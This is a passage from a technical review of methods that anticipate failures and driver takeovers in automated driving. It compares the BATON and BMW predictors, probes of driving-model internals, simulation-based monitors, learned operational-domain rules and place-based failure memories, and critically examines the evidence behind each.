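The model may use the driver's inputs for detection, but for anticipation the team withheld six signals that record whether and how hard the driver is pressing the pedals or turning the wheel. Anticipation samples from before a takeover also had to end at least one second before the driver first acted. In the example where the driver brakes at 10.0 seconds, a detection sample could end anywhere from 7.1 to 10.1 seconds, but an anticipation sample had to end by 9.0 seconds.

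The filter removed more than the last second. Only 92 of the 217 takeovers in the test set had any usable sample left, and shortening the gap from one second to half a second brought back only four more. This implies that in about 120 takeovers a driver input had already registered about two and a half seconds before the assistance went off. Many of these drivers may have been resting a firm hand on the wheel or steering along with the system. Wang and Zhou counted steering only when the wheel was actually turning, which probably explains why their typical interval is so much shorter.

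The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of warnings that are right, and recall is the detection rate. The area is roughly the average precision across all thresholds. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the base rate, which here is the share of samples that precede a takeover.

| Input | Detection | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| None (base rate) | 0.120 | 0.035 |
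| The car's signals | 0.479 | 0.056 |
| The car's signals and the driver's posture | 0.514 | 0.070 |
| The car's signals and video, in a neural network | 0.398 | 0.058 |
| The car's signals over 60 seconds | 0.497 | 0.068 |

The drop from 0.479 to 0.056 is partly due to a lower base rate, the score expected from guessing. The same kind of model went from four times the base rate to 1.6 times. The best anticipation score was twice the base rate, and on a second set of 26 drivers it was 2.6 times. The data contain some information about the coming takeover, but very little. The six withheld signals did not include the indicators, so if a driver signalled before a turn, that could still have helped the model predict the takeover.

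The gap between detection and anticipation is clearer when false alarms are counted per hour. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per hour, the best detection model caught 28% of takeovers, and the best anticipation model caught two of 92. Over the roughly 16 hours of the test, the detection model would have given about 61 correct alarms and 16 false ones, although many of the drivers were already acting.

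Detection works well only for some takeovers. The score per takeover was 0.72 when only the steering assistance went off, but 0.05 when steering and speed control went off together, the case that matters most for safety.

Openpilot's own driving model also estimates how likely a disengagement is. On five test drives with these estimates, openpilot's model scored 0.293 for detection and a model trained on BATON's signals scored 0.771, with a base rate of 0.122. These drives had too few takeovers to test anticipation.

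### Why the BMW predictor did so much better

Kuhn's predictor identified over 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with less than 15% false positives, while BATON's models could barely predict one to three seconds ahead. Several differences between the studies could explain this gap, and researchers have tested only some of them.

The even split in Kuhn's test data does not explain why his predictor scored higher than those in BATON. At BATON's base rate of 3.5%, about 17% of its alarms would have been right at the threshold that catches 86% of positive cases. That share should be higher at stricter thresholds, so the predictor's area under the precision-recall curve would be at least 0.15, more than twice BATON's best score for anticipation.

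Of the possible explanations, BATON tested leakage of driver inputs most directly, though only on its own recordings. Kuhn left pedal inputs out of his predictor but included speed, acceleration and steering angle, which all change once a safety driver starts to intervene. This could have raised his average accuracy, but it is less likely to have helped seven seconds ahead. Most drivers will not have begun to act that early, and a hand resting on the wheel affects his five variables only if it moves the car.

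Wang and colleagues also tested whether their models were too simple or had too little history. They tried up to 60 seconds of data, larger networks with video from both cameras, and a network that learned from a second model with access to the driver's inputs. None scored above 0.070. Kuhn's best predictor used only a few seconds of data, so its advantage did not come from a longer history. The BATON team concludes that the recordings lack the information needed to anticipate takeovers, and suggests adding eye tracking or physiological measurements such as heart rate. The scores are imprecise because the test set has only 92 takeovers from 20 drivers, but the uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between anticipation and detection.

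Familiar drivers and cars could also make prediction easier. BATON tests its models on drivers who are not in the training data, usually in cars that are not in it either. Kuhn's recordings came from one manufacturer's test fleet, and the same safety drivers may appear in both training and testing. In BATON, familiarity had a modest effect on detection, with scores of 0.532 for later drives by known drivers, 0.479 for new drivers and 0.443 for new car models. But for predicting when a driver would switch the assistance on, training on the same driver's earlier drives nearly doubled the score, from 0.236 to 0.454. Switching on is a matter of habit, and takeovers may be too, but BATON did not run these comparisons for anticipating takeovers.

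The two studies also chose their uneventful samples differently. Kuhn's samples may have let his predictor score well just by recognising the kind of road. Wang and colleagues limited the uneventful samples from each drive in proportion to its takeovers, so a drive without takeovers contributed none. Their models had to find the moment of the takeover within a drive, and recognising a difficult kind of trip did not help. The choice of samples could explain much of the difference, but nobody has rescored either dataset with the other's method.

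The cars also differed. Kuhn used a Level 3 prototype that planned its own path through city junctions. In BATON, 96% of the takeovers and activations come from cars in which openpilot steered and the factory cruise control set the speed. The prototype's failures may have been more regular, but this is a guess without recordings from both kinds of car under one protocol.

Finally, the models had different targets. Kuhn and colleagues combined automatic safety shutdowns with interventions by safety drivers, whose job was to let the car drive until something went wrong. BATON recorded people on everyday drives. The 103 Tesla users interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* said they disengaged it for reasons that included being in a hurry, having only a short way to go, enjoying driving, and feeling embarrassed in front of other road users. A road-facing camera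 can't detect these reasons, and training on past failures wouldn't help predict these takeovers, because the automation hadn't failed.

This is probably the most important difference, and the follow-up to ADAS-TO gives some support for that view. Wang and Zhou removed turns, lane changes and traffic lights and looked only at cars closing on another vehicle. Their model then caught 29% of disengagements at least a second ahead while flagging 5% of the other episodes. That is modest but much more than BATON's models achieved, though the comparison is loose because the two studies chose their samples differently.

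A direct test would repeat the anticipation task on forced takeovers alone. BATON's published scores do not separate takeovers by reason, and only about 11 of its 217 test takeovers happened without a driver input, too few for a reliable result. ADAS-TO is more promising. Reviewers examined 749 of its safety-critical takeovers and found that 323 involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the vehicle was plainly visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the logged data. Wang and Zhou caution that the recordings do not show which component was at fault. Still, these drivers most likely took over because the car had misjudged the road, so their takeovers are much more like BMW's disengagements than takeovers made to turn into a side street are.

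## Warnings read from inside the driving model

The BMW predictor used the car's motion, camera images and planned path, but not the driving model's internal computation. To get from a camera image to a steering command, a driving model produces thousands of intermediate numbers that represent nearby vehicles, lane edges and the car's own next move. If this computation goes wrong before the driving does, a second model might detect the error and warn the driver earlier.

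A car needs an indirect sign like this because it cannot check its perception directly. It can compare its speed with the limit, but it has no correct list of pedestrians to compare with the ones it has detected. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes four indirect checks. A car can compare its result with another sensor, test it against known facts such as the laws of motion, check that it stays consistent over time, or monitor how the neural network reaches its decision. In a simple version of the last method, engineers record which units in a layer switch on for each training image, and the car flags any new combination as suspicious. The network's own confidence score can be high even when the network is wrong. Given 10,000 pictures of clothes, a network trained to read handwritten digits classified about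 4,000 of them as digits with at least 95% confidence.

### ThirdEye and the attention map

An attention map shows how strongly each pixel of the camera image influences the steering. On a clear road, most of the influence comes from the lane edges. Shortly before a failure, some of it may shift to the background. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) turns these maps into a confidence score. It builds each map by estimating how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering angle. One of its two best versions then measures how much the map changes from one image to the next. The method needs no recorded failures. The team used drives in sunshine to set the alarm threshold at a level that about 5% of ordinary driving would exceed.

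Stocco and colleagues tested the tool in a simulator, where a lane-keeping model drove at 30 mph (48 km/h) and left the road 349 times. Bad weather or darkness caused about a third of these failures, and the rest came from models they had deliberately made faulty. The tool predicted 98% of the failures three seconds ahead, but only 44% of its alarms were correct. It performed almost equally well one second and three seconds ahead. They explain that the faulty models were uncertain all the time, so the tool may have been detecting a bad model rather than an approaching failure.

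SelfOracle, an earlier predictor that examines only the camera images, caught at most 75% of the failures three seconds ahead. The gap between ThirdEye and SelfOracle was widest for the faulty models, where ThirdEye caught all the failures and SelfOracle caught 54%. A faulty model on a sunny day receives normal images, so checking them reveals little. The car's steering might also have revealed the fault, but SelfOracle did not receive steering data. The comparison therefore shows that images alone are not enough, but it does not show that a predictor needs data from inside the model.

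### Structured Representation Probing

Many newer driving models are end-to-end, meaning one network turns camera images into a planned path. Some still keep separate sets of numbers for each nearby road user, for the car's own motion and plan, and for pieces of road such as lanes and stop lines. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, October 2026; not the Liang who wrote the Delft dissertation) uses these sets to predict failures. Its method is a probe, a very simple model trained on the internal numbers of another network. The driving model is frozen, so the probe cannot change how the car drives.

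The probe gives every element, such as one van or one lane, a risk score:

ℓ = w·x + b

Here x is the list of numbers that describes the element, and w and b are learned weights. Road users, the car itself and the road each have their own weights, because a number that signals danger for a van may mean something else for a lane. The probe then combines the scores of all N elements:

g = log[(e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₂ + … + e^ℓ_N) / N]

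and converts g into a warning score between 0 and 1 with 1/(1 + e^−g).

Suppose a scene has nine harmless elements with a score of −4 each and a van with a score of 3. A plain average would be −3.3, which gives a warning score of only 4%, because the harmless elements outweigh the van. The formula gives g = 0.71 and a warning score of 67%. Dividing by N keeps the score from rising just because the scene has more elements, but harmless elements still lower it. With 90 more of them, the same van would produce a warning score of 18%.

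For training, Liang and colleagues labeled a moment as dangerous if the car collided, ran a red light or stop sign, or left its route within the next two seconds. They also trained the probe to distinguish collisions with moving road users, collisions with fixed objects, and rule violations. This improved the general warning, although the car uses only the combined score.

Three driving models, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, drove 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. They controlled the car throughout, so their errors could build up, unlike those of Hecker's model. The researchers split the routes into 132 for training, 44 for tuning and 44 for testing. Temporal consistency was usually the strongest of the three rival methods. It measures how much the car's recent plans and commands change, much like the conflicting plans that Kuhn used.

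| Driving model | Predictor | AUROC | Failures with an alarm | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Probe | 0.833 | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 50.5% | 0.63 s |
| UniAD | Probe | 0.868 | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 57.3% | 0.77 s |
| VAD | Probe | 0.853 | 71.3% | 1.23 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 72.3% | 1.16 s |

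To measure lead time, the researchers took the first failure on each route and looked for the earliest alarm in the two seconds before it. Lead time was therefore capped at two seconds, and a missed failure counted as zero. Excluding misses, UniAD's alarms came about 1.5 seconds early on average. With a three-second window, the average including misses rose to about 1.7 seconds for UniAD and VAD and 1.0 for DriveTransformer. That might be enough for an alert driver to take over or for the car itself to brake.

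All the alarm figures allow a false positive rate of 5%, which amounts to three minutes of false alarm in an hour of uneventful driving. They are also generous, because a single alarm lasting a twentieth of a second anywhere in a two-second window counts as a warning. Flagging 5% of moments at random would put an alarm in 87% of these windows, with an average lead time of almost 1.2 seconds. Real false alarms come in clusters, so they fall in fewer windows. Even so, one of the other rival methods was credited with predicting 49% of the failures on UniAD, although its AUROC of 0.52 was barely better than guessing. The AUROC is therefore better evidence for the probe than the lead time. On VAD, the probe's advantage over temporal consistency is small by either measure.

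### The audit of September 2026

A month earlier, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, asked whether a predictor needs access to the driving model's internals. Their models included VAD, which also appears in the October tests. They ran VAD on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving, and compared its planned path with the path the human driver took over the next three seconds. In their main test, they counted a failure when the two paths were more than two metres apart on average.

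A probe of 512 numbers from inside the driving model reached an AUROC of 0.868. The outside predictor reached 0.924 with only 24 numbers, which described the car's current state, the navigation command and six points on the planned path. Adding the internal numbers to its input did not help.

| Definition of failure | Inside only | Outside only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2 m from the human's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
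| Over 1 m to the side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Touches the road edge where the human did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Comes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |

The main test favours the outside predictor because it receives the planned path, which is half of the definition of failure. Advani and colleagues therefore added tests involving the road edge and other road users. The outside predictor did not receive the positions of either. It still did better on the road-edge test, but both kinds of predictor were equally weak on the test with other road users.

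The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. In a version of the main test that also counted new collisions as failures, the probe reached 0.844, compared with 0.753 for the car's state and command alone and 0.815 for the path and command alone. From these comparisons, the researchers would have concluded that access to the inside of the driving model helps. But the outside predictor reached 0.900 when it used all 24 numbers together, which is higher than the probe.

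The navigation command offered a shortcut like the one in the BMW data. With failure defined as heading more than 10° away from the human's direction, the command alone scored 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among sharp turns, where a warning would be most useful, every predictor performed close to chance.

The audit weakens a common argument for inside access. A probe that predicts failures shows that the model's internal numbers contain useful information, but the same information may be available outside the model. Much of it is presumably in the planned path, which the model computes from these numbers. To show that inside access helps, researchers have to add the internal numbers to a strong outside predictor and find an improvement. Advani and colleagues found no improvement distinguishable from chance with either VAD or LaneSegNet, a network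 that maps lanes from camera images. They used fairly simple predictors and only two networks, so more elaborate methods could still find one.

### Whether the audit applies to the October probe

The audit's objection applies to the October experiment, and the experiment's results do not resolve it, because Liang and colleagues did not compare their probe with a predictor trained on the car's state, command and planned path. The three methods they compared it with calculate risk from the car's plans, its commands and the predicted movements of other vehicles, whereas the probe learned from recorded failures. The probe's lead could come from that training as much as from its access to the driving model's internals.

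One of their own results suggests this. On 220 new routes, the complete DriveTransformer probe flagged 68% of failures. It flagged 41% without the numbers for the car itself, compared with 63% without those for other road users and 67% without those for the road. The numbers for the car itself represent its motion and plan, which an outside predictor already has.

The October failures, however, were collisions and traffic violations by a car that was driving itself, not departures from a human's path in a replay, so information about other road users could matter more for them. In the original test, a DriveTransformer probe trained only on other road users had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.795 for one trained only on the car itself and 0.833 for the full probe. Information about other road users therefore seems to improve the probe, although the driving system's ordinary list of detected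 objects might provide the same benefit. In the audit, a probe of 32 road users was no better than the outside predictor at predicting close approaches.

A straightforward test would be to train an outside predictor on the October recordings, with the same labels and routes, and then add the driving model's internal numbers to see whether the predictions improve. Until somebody does this, the October results support training a predictor on a driving model's failures, but not the claim that the predictor has to read the model's internal numbers.

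The internal numbers may also lack the information a warning needs. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, probed driving models that had learned from recorded driving or by trial and error in simulation. The models drove well overall, but in near-collisions they often failed to predict in time how surrounding vehicles would move. If a model has not predicted that a van will pull out, a probe cannot read that prediction from it.

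### Forecasting distance from the lane centre

Many carmakers buy their learned components from suppliers and cannot look inside them. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand designed a predictor for this situation in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024). It uses recent steering outputs, recent distances from the lane centre and the weather to forecast how far the car will be from the centre over the next three seconds. They counted a distance of five metres as a violation.

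The forecast is a range, so the car can act on the cautious end. For example, the middle forecast might put the car 3.5 metres from the centre in three seconds, with a 5% chance that it will be more than 5.2 metres away. The middle forecast alone would give no reason for alarm, but 5.2 metres is past the limit.

Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks on simulated drives from the ThirdEye experiments, cut into 175 episodes totalling about 51 minutes. A network that did not receive the steering outputs had the smallest error for the middle forecast, but one that did receive them had the smallest error for the cautious forecast and was the most accurate at predicting imminent violations. The test data came from later in the same episodes, so the experiment gives little evidence about performance on unfamiliar roads. The simulator also supplied the car's exact distance from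 the centre, which a real car would have to estimate, perhaps with the same camera that was causing the problem.

### A predictor that chooses what to record next

A predictor can miss dangers that were rare in its training data, wherever it gets its information. More driving helps only if it includes the situations that the predictor gets wrong. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, July 2026) uses the predictor's errors to choose which situations to simulate next. It reads the messages that the parts of Baidu's Apollo driving software send to one another, such as detected obstacles, predicted movements, the planned path and control commands. Engineers need access to the software, but not to the inside of any neural network.

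Apollo drove in two situations in CARLA: a motorway where other cars cut in and brake, and a junction where other vehicles turn or cross in front of it. After running random variants of each for six hours, the researchers trained a predictor to estimate the chance of a collision within the next three seconds, then ran the selection in rounds.

A round at the junction might begin with a randomly picked earlier run in which an oncoming car turned across Apollo's path. EvoEye finds runs with similar speeds and starting times and checks how far the predictor's estimates were from what happened. It adds the group's average error to the spread of its errors, because a large spread suggests that a small change in the situation can expose a weakness. If the sum is 0.6 and the highest sum for any group is 0.8, there is a 75% chance that the next run will be a close variant of the picked run. Otherwise,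 EvoEye picks new speeds and starting times from the whole range. Apollo drives the new run, and EvoEye stores it. After 20 new runs, EvoEye retrains the predictor on all the recordings, recalculates the errors and starts the next round.

The selection, random runs and a program that looks for collisions each had six hours per situation. The table shows the share of dangerous moments that each predictor then detected in a separate test, with thresholds set for a target false positive rate of 5% or 1%.

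| Situation and target rate | No new runs | Random runs | Collision-seeking runs | EvoEye's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 5% | 48.9% | 42.6% | 39.9% | 56.4% |
| Motorway, 1% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 20.4% | 32.3% |
| Junction, 5% | 64.8% | 69.5% | 65.8% | 75.0% |
| Junction, 1% | 25.2% | 42.0% | 35.9% | 48.4% |

Random runs are the fairest comparison, because the predictor with no new runs had less data. At the junction, more data of any kind helped, and the runs EvoEye chose added about six percentage points over random runs. On the motorway, the extra random and collision-seeking runs made detection worse. A collision-seeking program may keep finding crashes that the predictor already recognises. The motorway figures are less certain because that test contained only 25 collisions.

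Cheng and colleagues also report that, before any new runs, the predictor missed only one of 124 collisions and gave median warning times of 4.2 seconds on the motorway and 2.8 seconds at the junction. These times look long enough for an alert driver, but the alarm also sounded in most of the runs that ended safely. The reported precision implies false alarms in about 42 of 50 safe motorway runs and 26 of 33 safe junction runs. The motorway runs lasted about 22 seconds on average. Because the predictor was meant to detect collisions no more than three seconds away, at least half of the first motorway warnings came at moments the researchers counted as safe.

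### From the simulator to the road

None of the failures in these experiments happened on a real road. ThirdEye, the October probe, the lane-distance forecasts and EvoEye all used simulated driving. The audit used recordings from real streets, but its driving model never steered the car, so its failures are differences calculated by replaying those recordings.

The October probe has the best evidence of transfer, though only within CARLA. With the alarm thresholds fixed in advance, it flagged between 69% and 72% of failures on the 220 new routes, at false positive rates of 2.7% to 6.4%. On 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, it flagged between 50% and 68%. The driving models were the same throughout. An update to a driving model could change what its internal numbers mean, so engineers would probably have to retrain the probe for each new version.

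Speed is another obstacle. The probe adds less than 3% to the driving model's computing time, but the reported timings imply that UniAD needs almost a second for each step, even on a data-centre processor. A simulator can pause until the result is ready, but on the road a one-second delay would use up most of UniAD's average lead time.

EvoEye would be harder to use on real roads, because nobody can stage near-collisions in traffic to find a predictor's weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues let Apollo process simulated sensor data, so the test included its perception errors, but they covered only two situations. A manufacturer could keep using the simulator to choose difficult situations, then test the resulting predictor on recordings from its fleet.

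A fleet test of the October probe would need different recordings from those BMW's cars made. The test cars would have to save the driving model's internal numbers before each disengagement, or enough raw sensor data for engineers to recompute those numbers later with the same version of the software.

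## Learned descriptions of unsafe conditions and places

A car can use its route, maps and weather reports to warn the driver minutes in advance, but only if it has a description of the conditions to look for. One such learned description is "low sun on a wet road with faded markings". The car can calculate the sun's position from the date and time, get the state of the markings from a map that records it, and use weather radar to see whether rain is about to reach the road, so it can check the whole route before setting off.

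The least predictable condition in the description limits how far ahead the car can look. If the description also includes heavy traffic, the car can look ahead only as far as the traffic forecast is reliable. If it includes the contrast of the camera image, the car has to wait for the image and loses the extra lead time.

### A rule from 6,000 trips

In an invented example, a fleet has driven a westbound stretch of motorway 6,000 times in automated mode, and 45 of those trips ended in a disengagement there.

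| Sun | Road | Trips | Disengagements | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Dry | 4,000 | 8 | 0.2% |
| High | Wet | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Low | Dry | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Low | Wet | 200 | 24 | 12% |

A decision tree is a simple way to turn such a table into a rule. The program tries each condition and splits the trips by the one that best separates failures from successes. Here that is low sun, because 3.2% of the low-sun trips failed, compared with 0.26% of the others. The program then splits each group again in the same way. Among the low-sun trips, a wet road raises the failure rate from 1% to 12%, so the tree yields the rule "if the sun is low and the road is wet, hand over to the driver".

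A standard decision tree would not produce this warning by default, because it labels each group by majority and 176 of the 200 trips went well. Engineers have to give a missed failure more weight than a needless handover. The warning is justified once a missed failure counts more than 176/24, or about 7.3, times as much as a needless handover.

On an autumn evening, a car travelling at 100 km/h is two kilometres, or 72 seconds, from the stretch. The sun will be low and straight ahead, and cars further on have their wipers running. The car warns the driver that a handover is coming, much like the monitoring request in Lu's experiment. The takeover request can come later, but at least 374 metres before the stretch, the distance calculated earlier for a planned event at this speed. The car can then still stop in time if the driver does not respond.

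If the forecast gives only a 50% chance of rain, the expected failure rate is 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 1% = 6.5%. A handover is then worthwhile only if a failure is more than about 14 times as bad as a needless handover.

### What a rule saves and what it costs

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three measures for a monitor, a program that watches another system and raises alarms. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to alarms. In their general form, these measures compare everything that happens after each decision, which is rarely possible to calculate. A common simplification counts each failure as one unit of hazard and each needless alarm as one unit of lost operation, then divides the totals by the number of cases.

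In the motorway example, with drivers who always take over in time, three possible rules compare as follows:

| Hand over when | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sun is low and the road is wet | 0.40% | 0.35% | 2.9% |
| The sun is low | 0.53% | 0.22% | 16.1% |
| The sun is low or the road is wet | 0.62% | 0.13% | 32.7% |

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to 0.75%, the failure rate without any rule. The narrow rule causes about seven needless handovers for each failure it avoids. Extending it to all low-sun trips avoids eight more failures but adds 792 needless handovers, or 99 for each additional failure avoided. Whether the extension is worthwhile depends on how serious the failures are and how much drivers mind taking over, which the data don't measure.

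Guerin and colleagues warn that such figures are valid only for the system and domain that engineers tested. The test data must also represent that domain. If the fleet mostly drove in summer, the table would understate how often the sun is low, and therefore both the benefits and the drawbacks of the rule.

### Rules learned from simulated runs

A simulator lets engineers choose the weather and light instead of waiting for them to occur. In *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans applies a variation of a framework by Torfah and colleagues to one driving scenario. The framework treats the driving system as a black box and learns to predict when the car is about to leave the conditions in which it is safe.

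Engineers simulate drives under varied conditions and label each stretch by whether the car soon became unsafe. A program fits a monitor to these examples, then searches new runs for cases that the monitor gets wrong. It adds these counterexamples to the data, refits the monitor, and repeats the process until counterexamples become rare. Engineers can then use random runs to measure the remaining error rate. By a standard statistical bound, about 4,600 independent runs are enough to measure it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. This guarantee applies only to the simulator and its mix of conditions, so the error rate on real roads may differ.

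The monitor may use only what the car can observe while driving. A simulator supplies the exact grip of the road, and a rule based on grip might work very well there, but a real car could not apply it. The learned domain therefore has to be "monitorable", even if this makes the rule less accurate. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues address the same problem with short logical formulas about how signals change over time. A formula might require that visibility has stayed below 200 metres for five seconds.

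Cluitmans chose decision trees because they are easy to understand and quicker to train than neural networks. Their readable rules also let engineers catch mistakes. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) learn limits for an automated valet parking system. They first identify how the system could fail to detect an obstacle and trace each cause to conditions such as rain, fog, lighting, sun angle and speed. They then use decision trees and simulated runs to refine the limits.

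Some of the resulting rules make little sense. One places the car outside its domain above 43.79 km/h, while another places it inside above 56.64 km/h if rainfall is no more than 1.84 cm an hour. A car at 60 km/h in light rain can satisfy both. In heavier rain at that speed, the rules allow automated driving when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and forbid it when visibility is better. These are probably artifacts of the simulated data. An engineer can spot them quickly in the rules, but would find this much harder in a neural network trained on the same runs.

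### Fuzzy rules for a camera that misses cars

Strict limits such as 43.79 km/h treat 43 and 44 km/h as entirely different. Fuzzy rules instead rate how closely a case resembles a typical one. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses such rules to describe when the YOLOv5 object detector misses objects in camera images.

They took road images from BDD100K, a public collection, and ran the detector on each one. A list of eight values describes the conditions, including the weather, the type of road, the time of day and the brightness of the image. The program takes the images one at a time. It predicts whether the detector made a mistake, compares this with the truth, and then learns from the image. If the conditions resemble an existing group, the program updates that group's average, the prototype. Otherwise it starts a new group. It also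 merges or deletes groups that contribute little. The resemblance between conditions o and prototype p is

μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²),

where ‖o − p‖ is the distance between them and σ is the spread of the group. An image at a distance of σ has a resemblance of 0.5, and one at 3σ has 0.1.

The program formed ten groups from 6,127 training images and linked two of the groups to unreliable detection. One group contained dark images of city streets on clear nights, and the other contained images of city streets on overcast days. Salvi and colleagues excluded both groups and wrote the remaining conditions as a readable operational design domain, which covered 87% of the test images.

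The exclusions would be hard to use for a warning two kilometres ahead because each one gives exact values for brightness, contrast and clearness, which the car can measure only once it has the image. Without these values, the rule would exclude every clear night in the city.

Salvi's team also tested the fuzzy rules as an alarm inside the permitted conditions. The results below concern hazardous misses, where the detector overlooks a stopped car ahead and a collision would result. The middle column is the safety gain divided by the total hazard.

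| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

A monitor that flags 40% of images at random should catch about 40% of the hazards, so none of these monitors was clearly better than chance. The fuzzy rules rarely interrupted the drive, but they caught no hazards. The paper nevertheless concludes that the rules improve safety by reducing residual hazard. Salvi and colleagues argue that little safety was left to gain because they had already excluded the unreliable conditions. That may be true, but without a safety gain there is no evidence that a monitor can protect anybody.

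The test was also very small, since the published averages imply only about 13 hazardous images. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%, so the monitors were probably not all tested on the same images. When the researchers counted every missed object, whether hazardous or not, the fuzzy rules caught about 4% of the errors.

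This detector was far from safe even in the permitted conditions. In their safety calculation, the researchers put its miss rate in those conditions at 23% and assumed a stopped car every 500 metres. The real risk lies between two extremes. If every miss caused a crash, a car at 40 km/h would crash about 18 times an hour. That is far too pessimistic, because by their account the system would have to miss the stopped car in 14 consecutive images. If misses were independent, the chance of that would be about one in 800 million. The real chance is higher, because darkness and glare last longer than the 1.4 seconds those images cover, so misses tend to come in runs.

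### Mapping the conditions a system has already met

A different approach is to map the conditions for which good records exist and treat all others as possibly unsafe. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, developed at the German Aerospace Center. The method represents each record as a point whose coordinates are measured conditions, such as speed, sun angle and rain.

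The method first removes near-duplicates and sets some permitted records aside. It then places a bell-shaped curve on each remaining permitted point. The curve is wide where neighbouring points are close and narrow where a point is isolated. At any new point x, each curve i gives a value αᵢ between 0 and 1, and the method combines them:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_N)

Two nearby records with values of 0.5 and 0.4 together give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If a known forbidden point scores too high, the method repeatedly narrows the curve that contributes most until the score is low enough. Finally, it uses the records set aside to choose the score a case needs to count as inside the domain, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of permitted cases.

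The researchers tested the method on artificial shapes and on software that helps aircraft avoid collisions, but not on cars. The aircraft tests used 622,110 records for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the known domain. However, with thresholds meant to exclude 10% of permitted cases, it recognised only 59% of the vertical domain and 46% of the horizontal one. The records did not cover large parts of either domain, and the method excludes areas without records.

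The map can also handle gaps within the domain. In one region that the researchers had excluded, a simple outline around all the permitted points wrongly accepted 55% of test points. The new method wrongly accepted 4%, and 0.6% when it was given the region's records as forbidden points.

For a car, the score could fall gradually as the weather gets worse, so the driver could get a first notice well before the limit. Christensen and colleagues suggest such graded warnings. They also point out that the map shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If a fleet often drives into low sun on wet roads and often fails there, those conditions would count as inside the domain unless engineers mark them as forbidden. The method also requires permitted and forbidden records not to overlap. In the motorway example, the same conditions produced 176 successes and 24 failures, so engineers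 would have to decide that a 12% failure rate is too high before marking those conditions as forbidden.

### Remembering places

Unlike a rule, a memory of places can record where trouble occurred without naming its cause. In *Learn from experience*, Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) wanted to predict where a pedestrian detector would make mistakes. They drove the same route through Milton Keynes in England eight times over six months, covering 60 kilometres and collecting 70,000 images. A laser scanner with its own detector supplied the reference for identifying its mistakes, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

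For every location, the memory counts the camera's correct detections, k, and its errors, m. Errors include both false detections and missed pedestrians. These counts define a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. Its average is (k + 1)/(k + m + 2). The car considers the detector to be failing at a location if the true success rate is below a limit such as 0.6, and calculates the probability p of this from the curve. It should offer to drive itself only if

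p × cost of wrongly offering < (1 − p) × cost of wrongly declining.

Suppose the memory holds seven correct detections and three errors at a crossing. The average estimated success rate is 0.67, and the probability that the true rate is below 0.6 is about 30%. If wrongly offering to drive and wrongly declining are equally bad, the car offers. If wrongly offering is three times as bad, its weighted probability is 0.9 (3 × 0.3), compared with 0.7 for wrongly declining, so the car declines. At a location without any records, the probability that the true rate is below 0.6 is 60%, so the car declines even when the two mistakes are equally bad.

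The team compared two versions of the memory: one uses all earlier drives past the same place, and the other uses only those in which the place looked similar, so a night drive mainly draws on earlier night drives. Each drive served once as the test, with the other seven as the memory. The table shows the results as shares of all images, at equal costs and a limit of 0.6. An offer counts as wrong if the image contained any detection error.

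| Pedestrian detector | Memory | Car offers to drive | Wrongly offers | Wrongly declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older type | All drives | 6.6% | 1.4% | 51.4% |
| Older type | Similar drives | 41.3% | 12.4% | 27.7% |
| Neural network | All drives | 16.6% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Neural network | Similar drives | 32.7% | 14.1% | 30.7% |

With similar drives, the car made fewer wrong decisions than one that always or never drives itself. With all drives, it did so only when it used the neural network. With the older detector, 53% of its decisions were wrong, compared with 43% for a car that always drives itself. Even with similar drives, the older detector made errors in 30% of the images for which the car offered to drive, down from 43% of all images. For the neural network, the share fell only from 51% to 43%. Some of the neural network's errors may not be real, because the researchers suspect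 that it found pedestrians the laser had missed.

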